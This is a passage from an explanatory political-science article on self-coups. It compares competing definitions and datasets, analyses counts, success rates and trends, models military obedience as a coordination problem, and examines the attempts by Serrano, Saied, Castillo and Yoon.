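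| Case | Cameron | Goldsmith | Chin and Wright | Baturo and Tolstrup | Zhu Qi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujimori closes Congress, 1992 | Yes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Only from the 1993 constitution |
| Serrano closes Congress, 1993 | Yes, failed | Fits | Fits | Doubtful, as it lasted a week | Does not fit without a plan to outstay his term |
| Lukashenko's referendum, 1996 | No, ended in dictatorship | Doubtful, as it was slow | Fits | Fits | Fits |
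| Putin becomes prime minister, 2008 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit | Probably fits | Yes |
| Court lifts Morales's term limit, 2017 | Does not fit | Depends on "illegitimately" | No | Fits | Fits |
| Trump tries to overturn the election, 2020–21 | Does not fit | Fits | Yes, failed | Does not fit | Yes, failed |
| Yoon declares martial law, 2024 | Fits in part | Fits | Yes, failed | Does not fit | Does not fit |

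No case clearly meets all five definitions. The two in which a president closed a legislature, in Peru and Guatemala, come closest. The definitions give more conflicting results when the method is more legal or the target is an election rather than parliament.

Vladimir Putin could not run for a third consecutive term as president of Russia in 2008, so he endorsed Dmitry Medvedev, who won and appointed him prime minister. None of this was overtly illegal, so it does not meet Chin and Wright's test. Zhu Qi treats it as the model case of a figurehead, because Putin kept effective power and defeated the purpose of the term limit. The thesis tries to keep such judgements objective by relying on Archigos. A former office-holder whom Archigos does not list as the country's leader does not count, however much influence he retains. But the rules of Archigos can support listing either Putin or Medvedev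 as Russia's leader in those years, so relying on it still requires judgement. The same difficulty arises with Nazarbayev, who resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 but chaired its Security Council until 2022.

After Donald Trump lost the US presidential election of November 2020, he pressed state and local officials, and then Vice President Mike Pence, to overturn the result. The attempt falls outside Cameron's definition because Trump closed no institution and suspended no law. It also falls outside Powell and Thyne's rule for ordinary coups because he was the sitting executive. Chin and Wright count it as an attempt to coerce officials into reversing an election loss, and Zhu Qi counts it as a refusal to accept defeat. These last two definitions agree because an incumbent who ignores an election loss is both breaking the law and outstaying his term.

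Trump's lawyers argued that the constitution let the vice president reject electoral votes on his own authority. Many legal scholars disputed this, Pence refused to act on it, and courts dismissed or rejected most of the campaign's lawsuits. The federal criminal case against Trump ended without a trial after he won the 2024 election. Chin and Wright's label therefore rests on their own reading of the law, not a conviction, though Pence's refusal and the court rulings give that reading solid support.

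In February 2016, Bolivian voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again. Legislators from his party then went to the constitutional tribunal, which ruled in November 2017 that term limits violated politicians' human rights, allowing Morales to run again. Chin and Wright acknowledge that such a change may damage democracy and the checks on the executive, but they leave it off their list of self-coups because the procedure was constitutional.

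### When a captured court approves

Classifying Morales raises the hardest problem in defining a self-coup. If a leader controls the judges, their approval may be weak evidence that he obeyed the law.

Those who would accept the ruling anyway have a serious case. Legality is supposed to separate coups from rough but permitted politics, and a coder who can overrule judges loses that distinction. Politicians help appoint most constitutional courts, so capture is a matter of degree, and researchers may be quicker to see it in courts that rule for leaders they dislike. The same problem arises when a leader is removed. Supporters of President Dilma Rousseff of Brazil called her 2016 impeachment a judicial or parliamentary coup. Marsteintredet and Malamud reply that the relevant domestic and international authorities treated it as lawful. A scholar who disregards the Bolivian tribunal because its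 judges were politically motivated will have to explain why the same suspicion doesn't make Rousseff's removal a coup.

Honduras supports the opposite view. In June 2009 soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya, who had been seeking a constitutional change to permit re-election, and the Supreme Court declared the removal legal. Marsteintredet and Malamud nevertheless call it a coup and cite it as proof that a court's judgement of legality can itself be political. If judges cannot make an ordinary coup lawful, it is unclear why they should be able to make an incumbent's seizure of power lawful.

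A rule that defers to courts will record fewer violations the more completely a leader has captured them. For example, several presidents who had reached a term limit have claimed that their first term did not count because it began under earlier rules. Argentina's Supreme Court unanimously rejected this claim from Carlos Menem in 1999. Fujimori's allies in Congress wrote the same claim into law in 1996 and dismissed the judges who resisted it. In Burkina Faso, a constitutional council controlled by Blaise Compaoré's party accepted a similar argument from him in 2005. The claims were much alike, and the results depended heavily on how far each president controlled his judges.

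Marsteintredet and Malamud consider who should decide whether an event counts as a self-coup, and find fault with all four candidates: the press, the country's constitutional court, an international body such as the OAS, and researchers themselves. Journalists and scholars may lack information or have biases, and international bodies weigh diplomatic interests. Bolivia shows the difficulty of relying on a court. Its constitutional tribunal had allowed Evo Morales to run again on the grounds that term limits violated his human rights. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that indefinite re-election is not a human right, which undercut that reasoning. The tribunal reversed itself in December 2023, but by then Morales had fallen out with the government, so both rulings can be suspected of serving whoever was in power.

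Coders can avoid much of the difficulty by asking how the leader came to control the court. Fujimori dismissed Peru's constitutional tribunal by decree in April 1992, which he had no power to do. Because that purge was illegal, coders can date the self-coup to it without judging the quality of later rulings. In Bolivia, voters elect the tribunal's judges from lists drawn up by the legislature, which Morales's party controlled. That gave him a sympathetic court without any single step that was plainly unlawful.

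On this approach, Chin and Wright are right to keep Morales off a list of coups. His case belongs under executive aggrandizement, in which an elected executive weakens the checks on their power through a series of mostly legal steps. The strongest remaining objection is that the ruling may have been unlawful, since it set aside an explicit article of the constitution after voters had declined to change it. But if a disputed ruling were enough to make a coup, coders would have to re-decide every major constitutional case, which few political scientists are equipped to do. Morales's absence from the list does not mean that Bolivia's limits on the president held.

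Goldsmith's word "illegitimately" is broader. A coder could use it to include a ruling by a captured court, but the word provides no test for when to do so. The summary of Goldsmith's article in the EBSCO library database uses "illegal" instead, which would exclude the Morales case.

### Which definition suits which purpose

Chin and Wright's definition works best for comparing self-coups with ordinary coups. It requires a concrete, illegal act for both, counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, and covers attacks on elections as well as on parliaments. Because the act must be observable, the definition is also the easiest to check against news reports and court records. Adding Goldsmith's condition that the seizure be rapid makes self-coups easier to date, and has little downside as long as "rapid" can include the two months between an election and an inauguration.

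Cameron's definition is too narrow for counting self-coups, because only about one in five of the leaders on Chin and Wright's list suspended or annulled the constitution. It is still useful for his original question of what happens to a democracy when a president closes its institutions and voters then approve.

Zhu Qi's definition of an autocoup suits the study of how leaders outlast their terms. Using it would identify the extra years in office that Archigos records without explanation, including Fujimori's after July 1995. Zhu Qi discarded 229 of the 279 entries in the incumbent-takeover data because the leader had gained power without trying to stay longer. The resulting list mixes lawful amendments with cancelled elections, and it omits presidents who rule without a parliament only until their term expires.

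Baturo and Tolstrup's concept is the best one for studying how free of constraint a ruler has become, by whatever means. It applies equally well to a party leader in China and a president in Peru, and it covers both Putin and Morales. Researchers can't use it to measure how often attempts fail or to distinguish leaders who broke the law from those who changed it.

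## How many self-coups there have been and how many succeeded

Lists of self-coups since the Second World War contain from 35 to 147 events, and a list of incumbent takeovers, a wider category, contains 495. Most recorded attempts succeeded, with rates of 77 percent in one list and more than 80 percent in another, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Both the totals and the success rates depend heavily on what the compilers chose to include.

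### The event lists

Goldsmith compiled the largest list devoted to self-coups. He combined eight existing datasets with his own research and accepted 147 events worldwide between 1950 and 2022. For each, he records the perpetrator, the target, the method and the date on which it culminated. Another 90 incidents met only some of his criteria, so more than a third of the 237 plausible cases depend on how strictly he applied them.

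Baturo and Tolstrup have a much longer list because they include incumbent takeovers, which need not be sudden or illegal. Using eleven datasets and their own coding, they count 495 events by 279 leaders in 132 countries between 1918 and 2019. Zhu Qi started from that list, checked it against Archigos and a newer database of political leaders that runs to 2023, and searched news reports for further cases. The result was 83 autocoups in 63 countries between 1945 and 2023.

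In Asia Times, Chin and Wright count 46 self-coups by elected leaders from 1945 to December 2024, the last of them Yoon Suk Yeol's in South Korea. They compiled the cases over three years with students at Carnegie Mellon University, building on Colpus, the coup dataset introduced by *The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021). They called the self-coup data "forthcoming", and their article names only some of the 46 cases, so readers cannot use it to check each one.

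Two general coup datasets also identify self-coups, in opposite ways. Marshall and Marshall's (2016) *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook*, from the Center for Systemic Peace, lists "auto-coups" among the forced changes of leadership that it does not count as coups. It defines an auto-coup as a ruling executive, usually an elected one, subverting the constitutional order and imposing an autocratic regime. It names 35 cases, from Bolivia in May 1951 to Burundi in July 2015. Failed attempts impose no regime, so the list omits them, including Jorge Serrano's week-long attempt in Guatemala in 1993.

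The Marshalls seem to have worked from sharp falls in a country's Polity score rather than from the leader's acts. They date Juan María Bordaberry's case in Uruguay to November 1971, although he closed parliament in 1973, and Ferdinand Marcos's in the Philippines to November 1969, almost three years before he declared martial law. A few entries hardly fit any definition of a self-coup. In Bolivia in 1951, President Mamerto Urriolagoitía handed power to a general. In Algeria in January 1992, the president had already resigned and a High Committee of State took over. The entry for France in June 1958 names Charles de Gaulle, whom the National Assembly had just voted into office.

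The Cline Center, a research institute at the University of Illinois, treats the auto-coup as one type of coup. Its *Coup d'État Project* covers 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 never got beyond a conspiracy. One event can have several labels, so adding up the types would count some events more than once. By December 2022, for example, the project classified the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an auto-coup and a dissident coup. The Cline Center (2022) had first found the evidence on two of its five criteria ambiguous, but revised its classification as court documents and sworn testimony to Congress became available.

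Such totals are unsettled. The Cline Center (2022) dataset grew from 975 events in December 2022 to 1,161 in February 2026, according to its revision log. Of the 67 events added in February 2026, 47 came from a comparison with Colpus. Compilers routinely borrow from each other in this way, so agreement between two lists is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Other current coup lists still leave out self-coups. Powell and Thyne, who provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, have kept a definition that excludes them. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) likewise assume in *Coup leaders* that all coups seek to topple the political leadership.

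| List | Period | Total | What the compilers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baturo and Tolstrup | 1918–2019 | 495 events by 279 leaders | Any substantial loosening of the limits on a leader's power |
| Goldsmith | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 near-cases | Sudden, illegal power grabs by sitting leaders |
| Zhu Qi | 1945–2023 | 83 | Attempts to outstay the original term, legally or not |
| Chin and Wright | 1945–2024 | 46 | Illegal power grabs by elected leaders |
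| Marshall and Marshall | 1946–2015 | 35 | Incumbents who imposed an autocratic regime |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 coup events of all types | Auto-coups, as one label among several |

### The figure of 148

Reference works and commentators often cite a count of 148 self-coup attempts since 1946, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. They take the figure from a Washington Post article by David Nakamura, published on 5 January 2021, about fears that Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the election amounted to a coup. They repeat it without a definition or a list of cases.

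Goldsmith's 147 isn't clear confirmation, because his count starts four years later and ends almost two years later. It appeared in December 2024. The number for democracies is closer to Chin and Wright's work. Going from 38 at the start of 2021 to their 46 in December 2024 requires eight additions, and Kais Saied in Tunisia, Pedro Castillo in Peru and Yoon account for three. Other new events or revised coding could explain the other five. The two counts may share a source, but the arithmetic alone can't show that.

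Some people who repeat the figure extend the period to 2022 but keep the total at 148, which leaves out the attempts by Saied and Castillo. One commentator divided twelve successes by the 148 attempts and concluded that only 8 percent of self-coups succeed. The twelve were probably only the best-known successes, while the 148 was meant to cover every attempt. Chin and Wright's rate implies at least 37 successes by elected leaders alone.

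### From 279 leaders to 83 autocoups

Most of the difference between the totals comes from the counting rules. Chin and Wright count only self-coups by elected leaders, and if the 148 figure is roughly right, about three-quarters of all attempts took place in autocracies. That could account for most of the gap between their 46 and Goldsmith's 147. Zhu Qi's thesis shows the effect of a definition most clearly because it reports the number of cases before and after applying one.

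Zhu Qi's thesis describes Baturo and Tolstrup's incumbent-takeover data as 279 cases. Baturo and Tolstrup report 495 events involving 279 leaders, so Zhu Qi evidently used one entry per leader. Zhu Qi excluded the 229 leaders who had not tried to outstay their terms, which left 50, then added 33 cases from other sources for a total of 83.

The count depends as much on whether a list records events or leaders as on how it defines a self-coup. Fujimori could appear three times in a list of events, for 1992, 1993 and 1996, but appears once in a list of leaders. Zhu Qi merges repeated attempts by the same leader and describes them in a notes field, so the 83 entries cover more than 83 attempts.

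The exclusion of 229 leaders is hard to reconcile with Zhu Qi's argument that leaders expand their power in order to stay in office, because the thesis codes 82 percent of those who expanded their power as making no attempt to outstay their terms. One likely reason is that many rulers have no fixed term. King Sobhuza II of Swaziland, who is on the Marshalls' list for April 1973, had no term to outstay. Other leaders may have lost office before their terms ran out, so nobody could tell whether they would have left on time.

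The 33 additions make up 40 percent of the final list. Some, such as Trump's case, came after Baturo and Tolstrup's list ends in 2019. But a gap of four years is unlikely to explain all 33, so their list, though compiled from eleven datasets, probably missed some attempts to extend a term.

### Success rates by method

Zhu Qi gives the fullest breakdown of outcomes:

| Method | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
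|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling re-election | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Becoming leader for life | 7 | 7 | 100% |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| One-time extension | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Moving power to another office | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Refusing election results | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Installing a figurehead | 3 | 3 | 100% |
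| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| All methods | 83 | 64 | 77% |

Success rates also vary somewhat by region. In post-communist countries, 10 of 12 attempts succeeded. In Latin America, where many constitutions barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, 9 of 14 attempts to allow re-election succeeded.

The thesis gives inconsistent counts for leaders who refuse to accept electoral defeat. The table lists three attempts and no successes, but the text reports that one of four succeeded. The table is more likely to be right, because its rows add up to the 83 attempts and 64 successes that Zhu Qi gives everywhere else. The text may use a count from an earlier draft. On either count, refusing to accept defeat is the method that fails most clearly, though three or four cases are too few to give a reliable success rate.

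A wider search would probably turn up more cases. Marshall and Marshall describe three leaders who resisted an election loss and then lost power. General Guéï of Ivory Coast threatened to nullify the result in October 2000 and fled the country. Slobodan Milošević resigned in Yugoslavia the same month after trying to force a run-off. Laurent Gbagbo refused to leave office in Ivory Coast after losing to Alassane Ouattara, and opposition forces captured him in April 2011. Counting Trump, four such attempts failed and none succeeded.

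The perfect scores deserve more suspicion. Zhu Qi's example of the leader-for-life method is Sukarno of Indonesia, who tried to claim the presidency for life in 1963 and, according to Zhu, ultimately failed. Yet the table records seven successes out of seven for this method, though it may list Sukarno under another. It also records ten out of ten for "removing term limits", even though Blaise Compaoré's attempt to remove Burkina Faso's term limits in October 2014 ended in mass protests and his resignation, perhaps because the thesis merged that failure with his earlier success in staying on.

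Zhu Qi's reliance on Archigos means that every recorded attempt to rule through a figurehead counts as a success, because a president who installs a loyal successor and then loses control of him drops out of Archigos and never enters the data as a failure. The samples are also small. If every method had the same 77 percent chance of success, three attempts would still all succeed nearly half the time.

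Zhu Qi concludes from the perfect success rates that the outcome must depend on who controls the army, the courts and the legislature rather than on how lawful the method looks. Cancelling elections and ruling for life are among the most flagrant breaches of a constitution, yet they always seem to work. This explanation is plausible, but the table alone cannot establish it, because weaker leaders may not attempt such things.

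### Why most recorded attempts succeed

Chin and Wright say that about half of ordinary coup attempts succeed, and Zhu Qi uses the same figure. The Cline Center's data give 54 percent, excluding conspiracies that never became attempts. Part of the gap in success rates between ordinary coups and self-coups, roughly 25 to 30 percentage points, may come from which attempts leaders choose to make and which ones researchers notice.

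Leaders choose when to attempt a self-coup, and Chin and Wright observe that a president who attempts one presumably expects it to work. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* makes the same argument about ordinary coups, treating their rarity and high success rate as signs that plotters act only when they are likely to succeed.

Suppose that ten presidents would like to close their legislatures, and that their chances of success are 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 percent, for an average of 50 percent. If only those with a chance above 60 percent go ahead, the four who act will have chances of 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent. A list of such attempts would show, on average, a success rate of 80 percent. That rate is a fair forecast for a leader who has already made an attempt, but it greatly overstates the chance that a leader picked at random would succeed.

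Plotters of ordinary coups also choose when to act, so selection explains the gap in success rates only if incumbents choose better. They probably do, because a president can appoint the commanders, sound them out and wait for a better time. Officers who conspire against him risk arrest with every person they approach, so they may have to act when their odds are poor or not act at all.

An incumbent can also back down without anyone recording a failure. If a president asks his generals about martial law and drops the idea when they say they will refuse, there is no attempt for a coder to date. Researchers have trouble finding failures even among ordinary coups. The Marshalls are confident that they have recorded every successful coup since 1946, but less confident about failed attempts and least confident about plots. They still list plots against leaders, which lower the success rate if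 counted, but have no matching category for plots by leaders.

Some failed self-coups are listed under other categories. On 8 May 1951 President Arnulfo Arias of Panama announced that he would suspend the constitution and restore the more authoritarian one from his previous term. The National Assembly impeached him, and he surrendered two days later after fighting around the palace. The Marshalls classify his fall as a resignation for "poor performance" or loss of authority, as they do the falls of Guéï, Milošević and Compaoré.

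Chin and Wright's results suggest that lists of self-coups may be missing some failures. Among elected leaders whose self-coups failed, they found only one, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who stayed in office for more than a year afterwards. Leaders may really lose office that often after a failure. But one who backs down and keeps his job attracts less attention than one whom parliament removes, so lists probably favour failures that ended in removal.

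If 37 of the 46 attempts on Chin and Wright's list succeeded and nine failed, the list would have to be missing 28 failures, about three times as many as it includes, for the true success rate to be 50 percent. Zhu Qi's list, which includes 19 failures, would have to be missing 45. Omissions on that scale are hard to believe for public attempts, in which a president announces a decree or sends troops to parliament, but easy to believe if every plan that an incumbent abandoned in private counts as an attempt.

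Zhu Qi's data also include lawful changes, such as Fernando Henrique Cardoso's single re-election in Brazil, but the figures do not show that these inflate the success rate, even though a president with a legislative majority can amend a constitution at little risk. Five of the methods usually work by rewriting the rules: enabling re-election, removing limits, granting one-time extensions, lengthening terms and moving power to another office. Together they succeeded in 46 of 61 attempts (75 percent), compared with 18 of 22 (82 percent) for the other six methods. If the leaders for life are counted as rule changes, as some of them should be, the rates are 78 percent for rule changes and 73 percent for the rest. Chin and Wright, who leave out lawful changes, also find a success rate above 80 percent.

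The number of successes also depends on when a coder judges the outcome. The Marshalls consider an ordinary coup successful if the new leader holds power for a month. By that standard, Serrano failed in Guatemala and President Mamadou Tandja of Niger succeeded. In 2009 Tandja, who is on the Marshalls' list, dissolved the constitutional court and held a referendum to stay beyond his second term. *coups and regimes* recounts that soldiers ousted him in 2010. A five-year test would count his self-coup as a failure, but it would also count many successful ordinary coups as failures, since their leaders often fall to the next coup.

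The lists probably overstate the success rate of self-coups because they miss attempts that leaders dropped early. Even after the corrections above, a public, illegal attempt by an elected leader seems considerably more likely to succeed than an ordinary coup.

### The trend since 1946

Chin and Wright report that about a third of the 46 self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1946 took place in the decade before December 2024, more than in any other ten-year period. That is about 15 attempts, or one and a half a year. In the roughly seventy years before that, there were about 31, or fewer than one every two years.

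Part of the rise comes from the spread of elections, because the list includes only attempts by elected leaders, and far more countries elected their leaders in 2020 than in 1955. But many countries already held competitive elections in the 1990s and 2000s, and those decades had fewer attempts than the most recent one. Recent cases are also easier to document, especially for researchers who began compiling cases in about 2021. A fairer measure would divide the number of attempts by the number of elected governments in office each year.

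The Marshalls' list has a different pattern. Of their 35 cases, eleven fall in the 1960s, eight in the 1970s, two in the 1980s and eight in the 1990s, but only three between 2000 and 2015. Many of the early cases were in newly independent states, such as Kenya, Zambia and Uganda, whose first leaders abandoned competitive politics. The list contradicts Chin and Wright less than it seems to, because it includes kings, leaves out failures and ends in 2015, just as the recent surge begins. It still suggests that incumbents also dismantled many constitutional governments in the 1960s.

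Chin and Wright write that ordinary coups were the leading cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War and that self-coups have been the leading cause since the Soviet Union fell. Their article does not give the number of breakdowns behind the comparison. Zhu Qi's figures are consistent with the claim, since 30 of the 83 autocoups (36 percent) took place in democracies, compared with 99 of 493 ordinary coups (20 percent). But over the whole period since 1945, democracies had more than three times as many ordinary coups as autocoups. The claim therefore depends on the decline of ordinary coups after the Cold War as well as on the rise of self-coups.

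Of Zhu Qi's 30 cases in democracies, 29 were in presidential systems. Presidents have fixed terms to escape and prime ministers usually don't, so a definition that requires a leader to outstay a term will rarely include a prime minister. The figure therefore reflects term limits more than the safety of parliamentary government.

Borderline cases affect how secure the ranking of causes is. Chin and Wright's cautious definition excludes lawful entrenchment such as Evo Morales's in Bolivia. Including it would raise the share of breakdowns caused by incumbents, so the definition biases the count against their conclusion. Ordinary coups have returned in parts of Africa, where soldiers removed elected presidents in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. These coups may have narrowed the lead that self-coups gained in the 1990s.

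Chin and Wright think self-coups have become more common partly because democracies no longer punish coup leaders as reliably by withholding recognition, aid or trade deals, and partly because politics has become more personalist, meaning it revolves around individual leaders rather than parties. They say the question needs more research. Weaker punishment would encourage soldiers as well as presidents, so it fits the recent ordinary coups in Africa but cannot explain why incumbents took the lead after the Cold War. Personalist politics is a more likely explanation for that because it strengthens the person already in office.

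Zhu Qi also finds that autocoups do more lasting damage. After an ordinary coup, a country's Polity score typically drops sharply and recovers to its earlier level within two years, whereas after an autocoup it stays down. Zhu Qi compares years within the same country, which removes fixed differences between countries. But this does not correct for the fact that four out of five ordinary coups hit governments that were not democracies, whose scores had less far to fall and were easier to regain.

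## Why some self-coups fail

A president cannot close a parliament alone. Soldiers or police must bar the doors, ministers sign decrees, broadcasters carry the announcement, and judges let it stand. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, point out that an army can overthrow a government by itself, but a president acting outside the constitution may command no force of his own and cannot expect courts or legislators to comply. Most recorded self-coups succeed because enough people go along. Jorge Serrano in Guatemala, Pedro Castillo in Peru and Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea all lost office because too few did. In Tunisia, Kais Saied gave similar orders in 2021 and stayed in power.

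### Obedience as a coordination problem

An officer who obeys an unlawful order may go to prison if the self-coup fails, while one who refuses may lose his career or worse if it succeeds. His best choice therefore depends on whether it will succeed, which depends on how many others obey, and they are just as uncertain about what he will do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh used this idea to explain ordinary coups. A War on the Rocks review of his work describes his interviews in Ghana with officers who had taken part in several coups, on the rebels' side or the government's. Most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with whom they supported. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they chose the side more likely to win. Singh also studied all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and rejected two other explanations, that coups are battles won by the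 stronger force and that they are elections won by the more popular side.

A small example shows how the same reasoning applies to a self-coup. Suppose that a president orders ten commanders to close parliament and needs at least six of them to do it. Each can obey, refuse openly, or stall by moving slowly and asking for clarification. The numbers, which are invented, give what a commander loses in each case:

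| Commander's choice | Loss if the self-coup succeeds | Loss if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 10 |
| Stall | 2 | 2 |
| Refuse openly | 5 | 0 |

If *p* is the commander's estimate of the self-coup's chance of success, his expected loss is 10 × (1 − *p*) if he obeys, 2 if he stalls and 5 × *p* if he refuses. He does best to obey when *p* is above 0.8, refuse when it is below 0.4, and stall in between.

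Suppose that two of the ten commanders are loyalists who would obey any order, two would refuse any unlawful one, and the other six follow the table. If those six put the chance of success at 90 percent, eight commanders obey and parliament closes. If news lowers their estimate to 50 percent, the six stall, only the two loyalists obey, and the attempt fails. The six have the same opinion of the president and the constitution as before, but they are less sure the attempt will succeed, and their doubt helps make it fail.

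This is why a leader tries to make success look certain by acting suddenly and appearing with his generals. His opponents need a public act, such as a court ruling or a vote, that every commander sees and knows the others have seen. Raising the penalty for obeying a failed attempt from 10 to 20 would also deter commanders, who would then need to be more than 90 percent sure of success before they obeyed.

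The idea that officers back whoever they expect to win is hard to test, because nobody can observe their private expectations and some people refuse on principle whatever the odds. Someone who refuses before the outcome is clear is probably acting on conviction, while someone who changes sides after a decisive vote is more likely to be following the expected winner.

### Serrano in Guatemala, 1993

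Serrano took office in January 1991, and his party held fewer than a fifth of the seats in Congress. By 1993 he was under investigation for corruption, and Pion-Berlin and colleagues write that he feared impeachment. On 25 May he announced that he was suspending parts of the constitution and dissolving Congress, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court. He also dismissed the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio. He told the Supreme Electoral Tribunal to arrange a vote for a constituent assembly within sixty days.

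The security forces cooperated at first. Police surrounded the homes of several officials, and de León Carpio escaped from his. But the judges of the Constitutional Court ignored its dissolution and declared Serrano's decree void the same day, and the electoral tribunal declined to organise the vote. Business leaders, unions, newspapers and Indigenous organisations joined the opposition over the following days. The United States suspended aid and threatened to withdraw trade preferences, which worried exporters.

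On 31 May the Constitutional Court asked the ministers of defence and the interior to help enforce its ruling. The army, whose officers had been divided, now told Serrano he had to go, and he left the presidency on 1 June. Vice-President Gustavo Espina tried to succeed him, but the court found Espina ineligible because he had supported the self-coup. Congress chose de León Carpio as president on 5 June. Serrano settled in Panama, which refused to extradite him.

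The week's delay fits the coordination account better than the idea that a loyal army simply defended the constitution. The commanders tolerated the closure while its prospects were uncertain and abandoned it once judges, businesses and foreign governments had all publicly opposed it. The court's request also gave them a lawful order to obey instead of the president's.

### Saied in Tunisia, 2021

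Saied, a constitutional scholar, won the presidency in 2019 without a party of his own. On the evening of 25 July 2021, after protests over the economy and the pandemic, he met military and security commanders and announced that he was freezing parliament for thirty days and dismissing the prime minister, Hichem Mechichi. He cited an emergency article of the constitution, but it required parliament to remain in session. Tunisia's politicians had failed to appoint the constitutional court that should have supervised emergency powers, so no judges could rule against him as Guatemala's had.

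Soldiers surrounded the parliament building that night. Its speaker, Rached Ghannouchi, arrived in the early hours and demanded to be let in, but the soldiers kept the gate shut. Crowds in Tunis celebrated President Saied's announcement, and Mechichi said the next day that he would hand over power to whomever Saied chose. By then a soldier or civil servant had little reason to think the attempt would fail.

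Eight months later, on 30 March 2022, more than half the members of the frozen parliament met online and voted to cancel Saied's emergency measures. He dissolved parliament the same day. The vote came too late to change what soldiers and officials expected, because Saied had been ruling by decree since September 2021. A referendum in July 2022 approved his new constitution on a turnout of about 30 percent, and he won a second term in October 2024.

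Sharan Grewal, a political scientist who interviewed Tunisian officers, explains why the army obeyed Saied in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (2024). Before 2011 Tunisia's dictators had kept the army weak and out of politics, so modest favours could win it over. Saied appointed a military doctor as health minister, put the army in charge of the pandemic response and promoted senior officers to ranks they had rarely held. Officers' professional training had also taught them to obey civilians. One general told Grewal that refusing the order as unconstitutional "would have been intervention into the political arena". *A Paradox of Professionalism*, also based on interviews with officers, adds that the army had recruited from groups outside the elite, who sympathised with Saied.

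*Coup in Tunisia* (2022) puts more weight on the army's gains since the revolution, arguing that the generals wanted a strong leader to secure their new money and influence. The two explanations are compatible, since an army that had only recently escaped neglect had something to protect. Under either explanation, the officers had reasons to obey Saied whatever his chances of success, and his early meeting with the commanders then removed most of the doubt that he would succeed.

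### Castillo in Peru, 2022

Castillo, a rural schoolteacher and union leader, became president in July 2021 and survived two attempts by Congress to remove him. Shortly before noon on 7 December 2022, with Congress due to debate a third motion that afternoon, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and imposing a night curfew. He promised elections for a new Congress that would write a constitution and, like Fujimori thirty years earlier, said he would "reorganise" the judiciary.

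Several ministers resigned within minutes. The head of the police later testified that Castillo had phoned and told him to close Congress and detain the attorney general, and that he did neither. The armed forces and police then said in a joint statement that they would not support any act against the constitutional order. Nobody locked the doors of Congress, so its members met early and voted 101 to 6, with 10 abstentions, to remove him. Removal required 87 votes, and the March 2022 motion to remove him had won only 55.

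Castillo left the palace with his family, apparently for the Mexican embassy, but his own police escort received orders to detain him and drove him to a police station. The attempt had lasted about two hours. Vice-President Dina Boluarte had replaced him as president by mid-afternoon. In November 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced Castillo to more than eleven years in prison for conspiracy to rebel, a lesser crime than the rebellion prosecutors had alleged.

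Castillo had the same army as Fujimori and faced much the same constitutional obstacles. Polls showed approval of roughly 10 percent for Congress and 30 percent for Castillo. But he doesn't seem to have secured any commander's support beforehand, whereas Fujimori's generals had tanks in the streets when he announced his coup. Some officials rejected Castillo's move within minutes, without waiting to see who would win, though the absence of soldiers on the streets must have made refusal look safe.

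### Yoon in South Korea, 2024

Yoon's conservative People Power Party lacked a majority in the National Assembly, and an investigation threatened his wife, Kim Keon Hee. Yoon prepared far more than Castillo had. The Hamburg research institute GIGA (2025) reports that he placed former pupils of his high school in senior posts in the army, police and intelligence service. It also reports that plans for martial law existed by March 2024 and that his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, secretly met the commanders of the units involved during the year.

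According to KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*, he called eleven Cabinet members to his office only shortly before the announcement, and several testified that he told them of his decision without inviting discussion. The constitution requires the Cabinet to deliberate on martial law, but the president can overrule its members, so troops could move whether or not the ministers objected.

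Article 77 of the constitution also obliges a president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly request it. Yoon's attempt depended on whether soldiers could stop 151 legislators from voting. Some of the times below come from two reports on the indictment of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who commanded a security group in the Capital Defence Command. They are Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라* ("Do not cross Seogang Bridge") and Kyunghyang Shinmun's *서강대교 넘지 말라*, which means the same.

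| Time, 3–4 December 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly before 10:30 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 p.m. | A decree bans political activity, including the Assembly's |
| 11:10 p.m. | The first soldiers under Cho leave for the Assembly |
| 11:17 p.m. | Cho tells his units to take riot batons |
| Shortly before midnight | Helicopters bring special forces to the Assembly |
| 12:43 a.m. | Cho's superior, General Lee Jin-woo, tells him to drag legislators out |
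| About 1:00 a.m. | Legislators vote 190 to 0 to lift martial law |
| 1:04 a.m. | Cho tells an officer at Seogang Bridge that his unit must pull everyone out |
| About 1:25 a.m. | Cho tells the same officer to wait nearby and stay out of the Assembly |
| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the Cabinet approves |

Police blocked the Assembly's gates, but many legislators climbed the fence. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked citizens to come. GIGA describes civilians physically confronting soldiers and keeping them out of the main chamber, and notes that late mobilisation gave legislators time to get inside. Troops did secure the offices of the National Election Commission, which Yoon accused of hiding fraud.

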